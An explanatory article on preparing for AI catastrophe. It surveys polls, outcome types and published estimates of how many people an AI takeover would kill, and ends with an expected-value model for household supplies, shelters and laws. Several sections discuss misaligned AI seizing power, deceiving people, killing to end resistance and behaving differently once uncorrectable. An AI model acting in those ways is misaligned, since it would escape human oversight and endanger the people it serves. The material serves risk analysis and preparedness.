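# Preparing for AI catastrophe: what individuals and societies can do, and how the scenario changes its value

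## What does preparing for an AI catastrophe mean?

Preparing for an AI catastrophe means taking steps now to reduce the harm if artificial intelligence (AI) caused a society-wide disaster. These steps include storing drinking water at home, preparing hospitals to treat patients when their computers are down, and passing laws that require humans to make certain decisions. The time needed ranges from an afternoon for a family to years for a government.

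*Preparedness* means taking steps before a disaster to reduce the harm if it happens, while *prevention* means making the disaster less likely. Replacing a frayed cable is prevention because it lowers the chance of a house fire. A smoke alarm is preparedness because it warns the family in time to get out. With AI, a developer practises prevention when it tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A water company that trains its staff to run the pumps by hand, in case an attack takes down its control software, is practising preparedness.

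Public debate about AI mostly concerns prevention. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Preparedness can support prevention, since blackmailers have less reason to attack a water company that can keep pumping through an attack. It can also hinder prevention, because both draw on the same budgets and officials' time.

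What a person should prepare depends more on a disaster's effects than on its cause. A family without running water needs the same stored water whether a storm, a burst main or a cyberattack cut off the supply. Some preparations help only with particular hazards, though. Potassium iodide tablets protect the thyroid only from radioactive iodine, and a storm cellar is dangerous in a flood. But nobody can predict in much detail how an AI disaster would affect a household, so it makes more sense to sort the possibilities by outcome than by cause.

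Arguments about AI risk often fail to distinguish between outcomes. People in the field share estimates of "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the probability that advanced AI ends badly. The nonprofit Globaia notes in *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* that people giving these estimates are answering at least four different questions, including whether AI will kill everyone and whether it will permanently subjugate humanity. A 20 percent chance of extinction would justify very different preparations from a 20 percent chance of subjugation.

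The probability of a catastrophe doesn't by itself determine what to do about it. The online essay *Varieties of doom* describes someone in 1900 who puts the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20 percent but rejects the conclusion that governments must ban industrial machinery. The example is about regulation, but the same reasoning applies to preparation. Someone who believes there is a one-in-five chance of disaster still has to ask whether a given measure would change the outcome and what people would have to give up for it.

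### The five outcomes

AI could bring about a disaster in four broad ways. People could misuse it, for instance to attack a power grid or design a weapon. It could cause an accident, for instance when a system trying to do what its owners want makes an error that nobody catches. A *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could do damage in the process. And AI could replace people so gradually, one job and one office at a time, that no single day looks like a disaster. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The question did not cover accidents or gradual replacement.

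The mildest outcome is a *service disruption*, in which people go days or weeks without normal power, water, payments or communications, but there are few direct deaths. Criminals or a hostile state could use AI to find flaws in the software that runs a grid or a bank, then exploit them. A company could do similar damage by mistake if an AI system managing its network pushed a faulty change to every site within minutes. Where many firms depend on the same few AI systems, a service and its backup may fail for the same reason, which is known as *correlated failure*. Official advice to households mostly addresses disruptions of this length.

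In a *mass-casualty disaster*, such as a pandemic, a war or a famine, a large share of people die and others survive. AI could give a small group the expertise to make and spread a dangerous germ. Armed forces that rely on AI for early warning could start a war because of a false alarm, and famine could follow if ships stopped and farms ran out of fuel. The survivors would face ruined cities and scarce supplies, but they could try to rebuild because no opponent would still be in control.

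In *disempowerment without mass death*, people survive but lose the ability to shape their own future. This outcome is easy to overlook because the shops and the electricity supply could keep working. A misaligned AI could seize power and leave people alive. A small group of people could achieve something similar by using obedient AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. AI could also take over work, government and culture step by step without any seizure of power, which is called *gradual disempowerment*. Three weeks of tinned food would not help someone whose labour no longer earns a wage and whose vote no longer affects what a government does. Preparing for this outcome has very little in common with preparing for a pandemic, and it deserves as much attention.

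An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. If nearly everyone survives, the result is disempowerment without mass death. A *takeover with many deaths and some survivors* is a separate outcome, in which the AI might kill people to break their resistance or as a side effect of taking land and energy for its own projects. People could make a takeover possible by accident, by leaving a gap in the controls on a powerful system, or deliberately, by removing those controls. Unlike survivors of an ordinary war, the survivors of a takeover would still live under the control of the AI that killed the others.

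Whether such a powerful AI would leave anyone alive depends on what motivates it, according to *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a comment on the web forum LessWrong. A system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare people just because they were using the matter first. But humans often have other kinds of motives. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge acts by the total good they produce, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy when they would give up so little by leaving Earth alone. This is decent evidence that a mind can have such motives, but much weaker evidence that a misaligned AI would have them, so estimates of how many people a takeover would kill vary.

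*Extinction* is the death of all humans. A misaligned AI could cause it deliberately, if it treated even scattered survivors as a threat, or as a side effect of remaking the land and air to suit machines. Misuse could conceivably cause it too, through several engineered diseases released together, and so could slow replacement, if machines gradually outbid people for the land and energy that feed them. Preparation is useless after extinction, so it can help only by turning what would have been extinction into one of the other outcomes. One way is to keep a group alive in a *refuge*, a place with enough supplies and staff for its occupants to outlive a global disaster and help rebuild.

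One outcome can turn into another. A power cut that lasted all winter would cause famine in a large city, and people who had lost all control over their future would have no way to object if the machines later needed their farmland. The speed of events also affects what people can do. Globaia sets out 17 scenarios for AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level ability to something far beyond it, ranging from a transition over decades to a leap within days. A slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct mistakes and legislatures time to act, while in a fast one a household or city has only what it already owns and knows how to do.

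### Why people worried about AI dismissed the question

For years, the people most worried about AI gave little thought to such preparation. A LessWrong thread on "AI doomsday prepping", from around 2023, illustrates why. A user called bokov asked what a person could do now to be among the survivors if efforts to align AI with human aims failed, and how this would differ from preparing for nuclear war (*All of bokov's Comments + Replies*).

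In one reply, a commenter dismissed the stocked underground bunker as a film fantasy. They thought the arrival of powerful AI would mostly lead to either everyone living or everyone dying. They expected the outcomes in between to be dystopias or very strange societies, and considered it unlikely that most people would die but some would survive, so nothing people ordinarily call prepping looked promising to them.

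bokov replied that the word "prepping" was a metaphor, agreed that bunkers were the wrong approach, and asked about a disaster that would look just like a nuclear or biological war except that AI had helped to bring it about. Another user, ChristianKl, answered that after a nuclear war caused by an AI, the AI would probably still be around and would probably kill the survivors. Could people then hang on as some animals do, the ones that humans do not value but cannot or will not exterminate? ChristianKl thought not, because people need a lot of space to live and grow food, and an AI could use that space for other things.

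If the only possible outcomes are that everyone lives or everyone dies, preparations are either unnecessary or useless, and every spare hour should go to prevention. But the commenter offered this split as a judgement, with no estimate behind it, and it covers fewer cases than it seems to. ChristianKl's answer works for a war that a misaligned AI starts for its own ends. It does not work for a war that two governments blunder into because a warning system misread a radar signal, since the faulty system would not go on to act against the survivors.

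Another participant in the thread came close to making this objection. This person wrote that the forum's members mostly worried about general AI that would decide to eliminate humanity, whereas disasters with survivors were much likelier to come from accidents with narrow AI, which is built for a limited task. So the neglect came partly from the kind of AI members chose to discuss. Someone else argued that even a hostile AI might leave survivors. Perfecting a plan to kill everyone would take experiments, data and time, and an AI limiting its use of these might choose a cruder plan that killed most people but left some alive in remote places. This is also speculation, but it does describe a way some people could survive.

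By treating the near-misses as dystopias, the original reply also conceded that there are worlds in which people are alive but badly off. bokov then asked who would lose the most in those worlds and who the least, which is a question about preparedness even if bunkers have no part in the answer. But the forum's habit of treating AI as all or nothing was hard to change. At least one contributor who wanted to write survival advice for households proposed to begin with pandemics, partly because so many people took that view of AI and partly because AI seemed so much harder to prepare for.

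### Public concern by late 2026

By late 2026 the worry had spread far beyond such forums. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 38 percent said very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, and 25 percent not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone needs only mild worry to be "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, warns that small changes of wording can shift answers substantially. Still, all five random-sample surveys that Roser compared found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, those more concerned than excited outnumbered those more excited than concerned by over five to one, up from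 about two to one in 2021. Polls that asked other questions also found widespread worry. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Concern has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals are concerned about that outcome, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Few voters treat the matter as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent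 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

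## If AI systems took power, how many people would die?

Published guesses run from about half of humanity to everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives an unusually explicit one in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if an AI takeover happened, about 50 percent of the people now alive would die "in expectation", and there would be about a 25 percent chance of extinction. The 50 percent figure is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would die. An equal chance of everyone dying and nobody dying would also give 50 percent.

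Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The notes are useful because they split one big guess into smaller ones that a reader can dispute separately. His definitions also affect the totals. He leaves out cases where AI systems gain power by paying or trading with people and mostly keep their side of the deals. He counts a person as dead if an AI turns them, without informed consent, into someone extremely different, or scans their brain into a computer against their considered wishes. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leaves every human dead within 300 years.

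He sees three ways a takeover could kill people. The AI might kill them to seize or keep power. Its industry might later make the planet unliveable. Or the AI might actively want people dead.

### Why slight concern could be enough

In Greenblatt's estimate, industrial expansion contributes most to the chance of extinction. He thinks an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of growth. It might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for energy and materials. An earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains why a wholly indifferent AI would not leave living things alone. Burning the plants and animals in a square metre releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area, though the essay gives this figure from memory.

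But AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would slow the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That delay would hardly matter to an AI that expects to use the resources of many galaxies for billions of years. He estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually control, so an AI that cared about people only very slightly might still spare them.

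Survival could be grim. An AI with very slight concern for humans might destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or keep them only as digital copies, which might take closer to a trillionth of its resources. Preserving the Earth would take more than either, though Greenblatt thinks it would probably still take less than a billionth.

An AI that cared slightly about people could also fail to save anyone. If it were impatient, it might count a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AI systems racing each other to expand might each fall behind if they spared people. Or an AI might never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at acting on small, easy priorities unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would be the same.

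An AI that took power might keep people alive because it had picked up some concern for them in training. Others, such as aliens it meets later, might also offer it something in exchange for keeping people alive. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, in which parties that can never communicate bargain by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. In comments on the post, he rated trade as more important than kindness, but put both above 50 percent.

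He estimates about an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least slight concern for people, and about a 20 percent chance that slight concern isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 percent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. He then adjusts for perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares a good deal more (more than one part in a thousand), which lowers the chance that its concern isn't enough from 20 to about 15 percent. He also considers that some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

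### How the total comes to 50 percent

Deaths from the takeover itself are harder to estimate. Greenblatt says it could kill most people or almost no one. A weaker AI would probably kill more, because it would have more trouble securing power while billions of people could still resist. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that temporarily needed human allies might benefit from sparing people.

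A commenter thought Greenblatt had set this part too low, because nuclear weapons already offer a way to disable humanity and an AI might start a war by faking orders or breaking into software. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people, and that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. The comparison with coups is limited, since human plotters need living people to rule and to work for them, and an AI with enough robots would not.

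The chance that an AI would actively want to kill people adds little to the estimate. An AI might develop strange preferences about people because they feature so heavily in its training, or it might harm them to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, partly because he expects an AI that reflected on its aims to end up caring about something less specific than the condition of people alive today.

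| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | about 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The averages in the right-hand column include the extinction cases. The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt gives as about 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that all the causes together kill about 35 percent of people. Those cases add roughly 25 points (0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.26) to the 25 from extinction, for a total of about 50.

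He doesn't show how he got 35 percent, but his other numbers roughly support it. Without the extinction cases, they imply that the takeover itself kills about 21 percent of people, the AIs' expansion about 16 percent and a wish to kill people about 3 percent. If these three causes are independent, they kill about 36 percent in total, so any serious disagreement has to be about the inputs.

### Few deaths, or nearly everyone

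One LessWrong reply to Greenblatt accepts some of his approach but puts little probability on intermediate death tolls. It gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

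Those three figures cover every way that superintelligence might turn out, including the ones where people stay in charge. Given a takeover, the author expects about 89 percent of people to die. That number follows if takeovers account for the 29 percent and the 8 percent but none of the 63 percent, and if the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, because (29 + 4) / (29 + 8) is about 0.89. On that reading, the forecast gives almost no probability to a takeover that leaves most people alive, which Greenblatt considers quite likely.

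The main argument is that people would fight back desperately if, say, the oceans began to heat up. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. An AI that killed billions as a side effect and then left the rest in peace would have to care enough to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind the deaths that followed. Defences also tend to keep deaths low until they collapse. Hospitals do this in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

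The reply also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 percent. But unlike a crash, which is over in seconds, a takeover could last months, and an AI could choose to stop killing once resistance ended. The argument about resistance is stronger, though it assumes that people would recognise the danger while they could still fight.

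The author also warns against assuming that a hostile AI would carefully weigh what it stands to gain and lose. When today's systems defy people, the author says, they are usually confused or self-consciously malicious. An AI like that might do something lethal even if it badly harmed itself, and then it would hardly matter how little it had to give up to spare humanity. Greenblatt does allow for irrational AI in his 20 percent, but only as a reason that slight concern for humans might fail to protect them, and he considers most obvious kinds of irrationality unlikely in very capable systems.

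### The argument that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known argument that AI would cause human extinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

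Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the way developers train AI can't reliably give it the aims they want. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's outputs score well, and nobody can predict from those numbers what the system will do in a new setting. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but the people it produced enjoy sweetness and invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Training an AI to earn human approval could likewise produce a drive that has little to do with human welfare once the AI has more options.

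An AI that took power could kill people without hating them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's comparison with orangutans. Most people would be glad to see orangutans thrive, but people clear their forests because they want the land. The book also argues that humans would lose any fight with such an AI, since it could copy itself in minutes, think far faster than people and invent weapons that no human can anticipate. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

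Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI wouldn't spare humans just because doing so required little sacrifice. The Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would give up only that share by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse to give. The comparison shows that a small sacrifice isn't a motive in itself, but Greenblatt never says that it is, and his argument depends on the AI also having slight concern for humans. Refusing to give a stranger $77 is also very different from killing him to save $77.

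The more important objection concerns what "caring a little" would mean. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on a small preference about people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit humans too. Even "free people getting what they want" can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

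Several of these imagined futures still contain living people, so they are better evidence that survivors would fare badly than that everyone would die. Greenblatt also expects a takeover to make the future much worse. Because he counts drastic editing as death, part of the dispute is over whether the altered people would still be the same people. Soares has also doubted that trade with aliens would help, since it is a narrow possibility and most versions involve a step that most people would call death.

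The remaining disagreement is about how likely an AI is to care in a way that keeps people alive. A reader who commented on the Redwood Research post agreed with the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, nearly all of it from dealings with aliens. Replacing 85 percent with 15 in Greenblatt's first multiplication lowers the chance that slight concern exists and is enough from about 70 percent to 12. Most people would then die in most takeovers. This number matters more than any other in the estimate, and there is very little evidence for what it should be.

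Kraus argues that nobody has shown how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, or that a misaligned AI would manage to seize power, given that people could guard laboratories better and use other AI systems as monitors. These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover will happen, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people would survive one.

### Could an AI physically kill everyone?

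A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set motives aside and asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, May 2025). The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by examining three hazards.

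If an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the war would be cataclysmic, but some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The RAND team found pandemics harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of engineered germs could probably kill almost everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, so an AI would have to go after them separately. The team could not establish that this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility" (RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

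Of the hazards considered, deliberate heating of the planet most weakened the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make far stronger greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" that may disprove its hypothesis, though the team was unsure how AI would play a key role in it.

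The team concluded that any of these plans could succeed only if the AI aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people for long enough, and kept running after the people who maintained it were dead. The team added that extinction from these three hazards is not plausible unless someone intends it.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. Once in control, an AI could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed, even by ordering some people to kill others.

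This objection shows why the RAND result doesn't contradict Greenblatt's. The team studied an attack on a world that could still defend itself, where people can seal off an island or shut down a chemical plant. Greenblatt starts after the AI has won, when those defences are gone and the AI no longer needs human maintainers. His main cause of extinction, an industrial economy that keeps growing regardless of whether people can live beside it, is also one the team didn't examine. The study is more informative about disasters short of a takeover, where it gives physical reasons to expect survivors even after a very bad war. The Rotterdam example supports the possibility of a takeover with few deaths, because an AI that could get a surrender by killing so few people would have less reason to kill billions.

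### What the survivors would have lost

Anyone who survives an AI takeover has lost power by definition, but if AI systems gain less power than that, humans don't necessarily lose any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *over* people from power *to* do things. Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. Power to do things can increase for both sides. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients.

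The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about the power to do things. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that humans must lose power, and Bales looks for the extra assumptions needed to reach that conclusion.

One reason an AI might use force against people is to control them, either to get their labour or to stop them from switching it off. But it would have to be strong enough to dominate people and still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their interference. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and notes that it might not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade, and between countries it often doesn't.

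The other way an AI could cause deaths is by taking the land, energy and materials that humans live on, even if it had no interest in people. It could do this if its goals extended over long periods and huge scales, but with more modest goals it would need much less. Bales considers it an open question which kind of goals AI systems will have.

He also distinguishes three kinds of loss. Under *domination*, an AI holds illegitimate power over people. Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer build a decent life because they lack food, shelter or the freedom to form relationships. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity has no say in where civilisation goes. One can happen without the others. If humans kept most of the Earth while AI systems built a civilisation across the galaxy, people might live well and still influence almost nothing that happened, a loss that a count of deaths would not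 include.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue vast goals without limit, but that the arguments for expecting this are speculative. He considers only AI systems that seize power, not gradual disempowerment.

### What the estimates rest on

These estimates rest on different assumptions, so they can't be averaged. Greenblatt gives a 25 percent chance of extinction if a takeover happens. MIRI's figure of over 90 percent assumes only that governments fail to act, so it includes the chance of a takeover as well as its results. Vermeer mentions forecasters who don't assume a takeover and often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 percent. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely could give an estimate in that range and still believe that a takeover would kill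 everyone.

All of the figures are estimates, not measurements. The RAND team could work from physical quantities such as warheads, farmland and tonnes of gas, but only because it left out what an AI would want. The other estimates depend mostly on what an AI would want, and for that they rely on comparisons to coups, plane crashes, orangutans and billionaires. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the verdict that people who offer odds of doom are giving a "gut feeling". Greenblatt would probably mostly agree, since he labels most of his inputs as guesses.

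The behaviour of current AI systems is only weak evidence about how many people would die if AI took power. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control, though there have been recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Even a long record of kind behaviour would not settle the question. Soares and Yudkowsky say that how an AI acts while people can still correct it reveals fairly little about what it would do once it could reshape the world, and no one can test that in advance.

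Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the expected death toll, such as whether it is 25 or 90 percent, shouldn't change what most people do. That is reasonable advice for someone working to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible at either figure, but it is less obviously right for someone deciding what to prepare, because the number of survivors matters a great deal to that decision.

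## How does the scenario change what preparing is worth?

A preparation is worth making if the good it would do, weighted by the chance of needing it, exceeds its cost. Written as a formula, the value *V* of a preparation is

*V* = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₙbₙ − c

Each *p* is the probability of one scenario, the *b* beside it is the benefit of the preparation in that scenario, and *c* is the cost in money and time. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so one of the scenarios must be that no disaster happens. The benefit is the difference the preparation makes, so a second torch is worth less than a first. People bear the cost in every scenario, even if they never use what they bought.

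### Why only the middle scenarios count

Preparations help only if things go badly but a person's own steps can still affect how badly. They are wasted if life carries on as normal or if everyone dies regardless.

This argument predates the current worry about AI. According to *Islands as refuges for surviving*, a paper on how people might outlive a global disaster, several researchers studied bunkers and other refuges and concluded that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to help. A small one leaves plenty of people outside the refuge to rebuild, while a large enough one kills the people inside too.

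How much preparing helps in a given scenario depends on the preparation and on who makes it. A torch is little help in a month without electricity, but a hospital with a generator and enough fuel can keep its patients alive. A household can do little about people losing political power to AI, but a legislature that acts years earlier might let them keep some of it. So it's a mistake to assume that nothing can help in a scenario because the usual preparations don't.

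The LessWrong commenter who dismissed bunkers thought a disaster in the middle range, where preparing helps, was very unlikely. Even if that is right, cheap steps can still make sense. Something that costs £10 and would be worth £1,000 in a disaster is worth buying if the chance of needing it is more than 1 percent.

### A worked example

The probabilities, costs and benefits in this example are invented. A household thinks that over the next five years there is a 70 percent chance of no disaster, 15 percent of a service disruption, 5 percent of a mass-casualty disaster, 6 percent of disempowerment without mass death, and 4 percent of extinction. To keep the calculation short, the example leaves out a takeover that kills many people but not everyone.

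The household values a life at £2 million, meaning that a person would pay £2,000 to lower their risk of death by one in a thousand. Governments use similar figures to decide which roads to make safer. In Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, a transport minister gives his department's value for each death prevented as £1.14 million in 2000 prices, a little over £2 million after inflation. Some economists use much higher values. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a figure of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which implies $10 million a life. With that value, every benefit in the example would be several times larger.

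Supplies of food, water and medicine cost £300 a person. They cut the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points in a service disruption and by 1 percentage point in a mass-casualty disaster. The benefit is 0.15 × 0.001 × £2 million = £300 from disruptions and 0.05 × 0.01 × £2 million = £1,000 from mass-casualty disasters, for a total of £1,300 a person.

A shelter that keeps out airborne germs costs £30,000 and holds four people. It cuts each person's risk of death by 20 percentage points, but only in a pandemic, and pandemics make up half of the mass-casualty cases. The expected benefit is 0.025 × 0.2 × £2 million × 4 = £40,000.

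| Scenario | Probability | Benefit of supplies (one person) | Benefit of shelter (four people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 70% | £0 | £0 |
| Service disruption | 15% | £300 | £0 |
| Mass-casualty disaster | 5% | £1,000 | £40,000 |
| Disempowerment without mass death | 6% | £0 | £0 |
| Extinction | 4% | £0 | £0 |
| Total benefit | | £1,300 | £40,000 |
| Cost | | £300 | £30,000 |
| Value after cost | | £1,000 | £10,000 |

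Now suppose the household decides that any AI able to kill on a massive scale would kill everyone, so it moves the 5 percent from mass-casualty disasters to extinction. It still sees a 30 percent chance that something goes wrong. But the supplies are now worth only the £300 from disruptions, which just covers their cost, and the shelter is worth nothing, so buying it would waste £30,000. Moving the 5 percent to disempowerment instead would have the same effect.

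Optimism about survival makes preparing worth more. The RAND team's physical reasons to expect survivors might persuade the household to move the 4 percent probability it gave to extinction to mass-casualty disasters. The supplies would then be worth £2,100 a person and the shelter £72,000. So the people with the most reason to buy a shelter are those who expect a terrible disaster with survivors, rather than those who are most pessimistic about AI.

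The example assumes that in a service disruption the supplies cut the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which would save one person in every thousand, or nearly 70,000 people in a country the size of Britain (about 69 million). The real figure is probably much lower, because a service disruption by definition causes few direct deaths. If the cut were a tenth as large, the supplies would still be worth buying, but almost entirely because of mass-casualty disasters. However, the example also leaves out some of the supplies' value by counting only deaths. People who go a week without running water are also thirsty, dirty and frightened, and most would pay something to avoid that.

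### What a count of lives leaves out

Counting only deaths is most misleading in the row for disempowerment. Nobody dies in that scenario, so on this measure a world under the permanent control of AI is as good as one in which nothing went wrong, and every preparation has zero benefit. Zero is a fair score for the household's supplies, but not for a law that kept humans in charge of the courts and elections.

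Few people who worry about AI would accept that. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a Toronto lecture by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that a takeover would kill many people, but said that even if it didn't, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

Comparing preparations therefore requires a second measure besides lives, one that covers people's welfare, rights and influence over what happens. Bales's three kinds of loss (domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement) are a reasonable starting point for that measure.

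We can include this measure in the formula by estimating how bad disempowerment would be compared with death. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person considers it a quarter as bad, or a loss of £500,000, and that a set of laws would reduce the loss by 2 percent. The laws would be worth 0.06 × 0.02 × £500,000 = £600 to that person, or about £41 billion to the whole British population. To someone who considers disempowerment only a twentieth as bad as death, they would be worth £120. There is little here for a household to buy, because a family can't buy working elections for itself alone.

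No evidence could settle whether a quarter or a twentieth is right, and some people would object to putting any number on rights. That is a reason to keep the two measures separate instead of adding them into one total. Official practice already allows for this. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), a review of the British government's guide to appraising public spending, a project isn't automatically poor value just because its measured benefits are less than its costs, and the Treasury doesn't simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratio of benefits to costs.

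People who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts on a preparation if they measure its benefit differently. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, considers refuges, which are well-stocked shelters with a permanent staff trained to rebuild civilisation. They look expensive per life saved, because each holds few people, but they might look cheap per future generation that gets to exist, because those few people could be the ancestors of everyone who comes later. However, Beckstead also argues that several things greatly reduce the difference refuges would make even if the catastrophe happened, such as the disaster shelters that governments and private owners already have.

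### Why the death toll matters more for preparing than for preventing

Greenblatt claims in his Redwood Research notes that moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what people do, and this holds up well for prevention. Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point. If a takeover would kill 25 percent of people on average, the measure lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at Jones's rate. If a takeover would kill 90 percent, the measure is worth $90,000 per person. A government is unlikely to spend even $25,000 per citizen on it, so the measure is worth taking in both cases. Any amount people would pay to keep control of their future adds equally to both figures.

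Counting future generations makes the death toll matter even less. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that existential catastrophes are so large in scale that even a tiny cut in their probability could plausibly have a very high expected value. If a takeover would ruin humanity's long-term prospects with or without mass death, most of that value comes from stopping the takeover, and the death toll changes the total only slightly. Even without counting future generations, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he models.

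Preparing for a takeover is different because it does nothing to stop one and can only change how people fare afterwards. Its value therefore depends on how likely a takeover is to leave people it could help. Greenblatt's claim covers disagreements as wide as a 10 versus a 90 percent chance that a takeover causes extinction. A preparation meant for survivors could help in 90 percent of takeovers at the low estimate but only 10 percent at the high one, a ninefold difference in its value.

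The average death toll isn't enough to choose a preparation, since very different outcomes can share an average. Food and clean air could determine who survived if each takeover killed about half of humanity, but they would make no difference if half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody.

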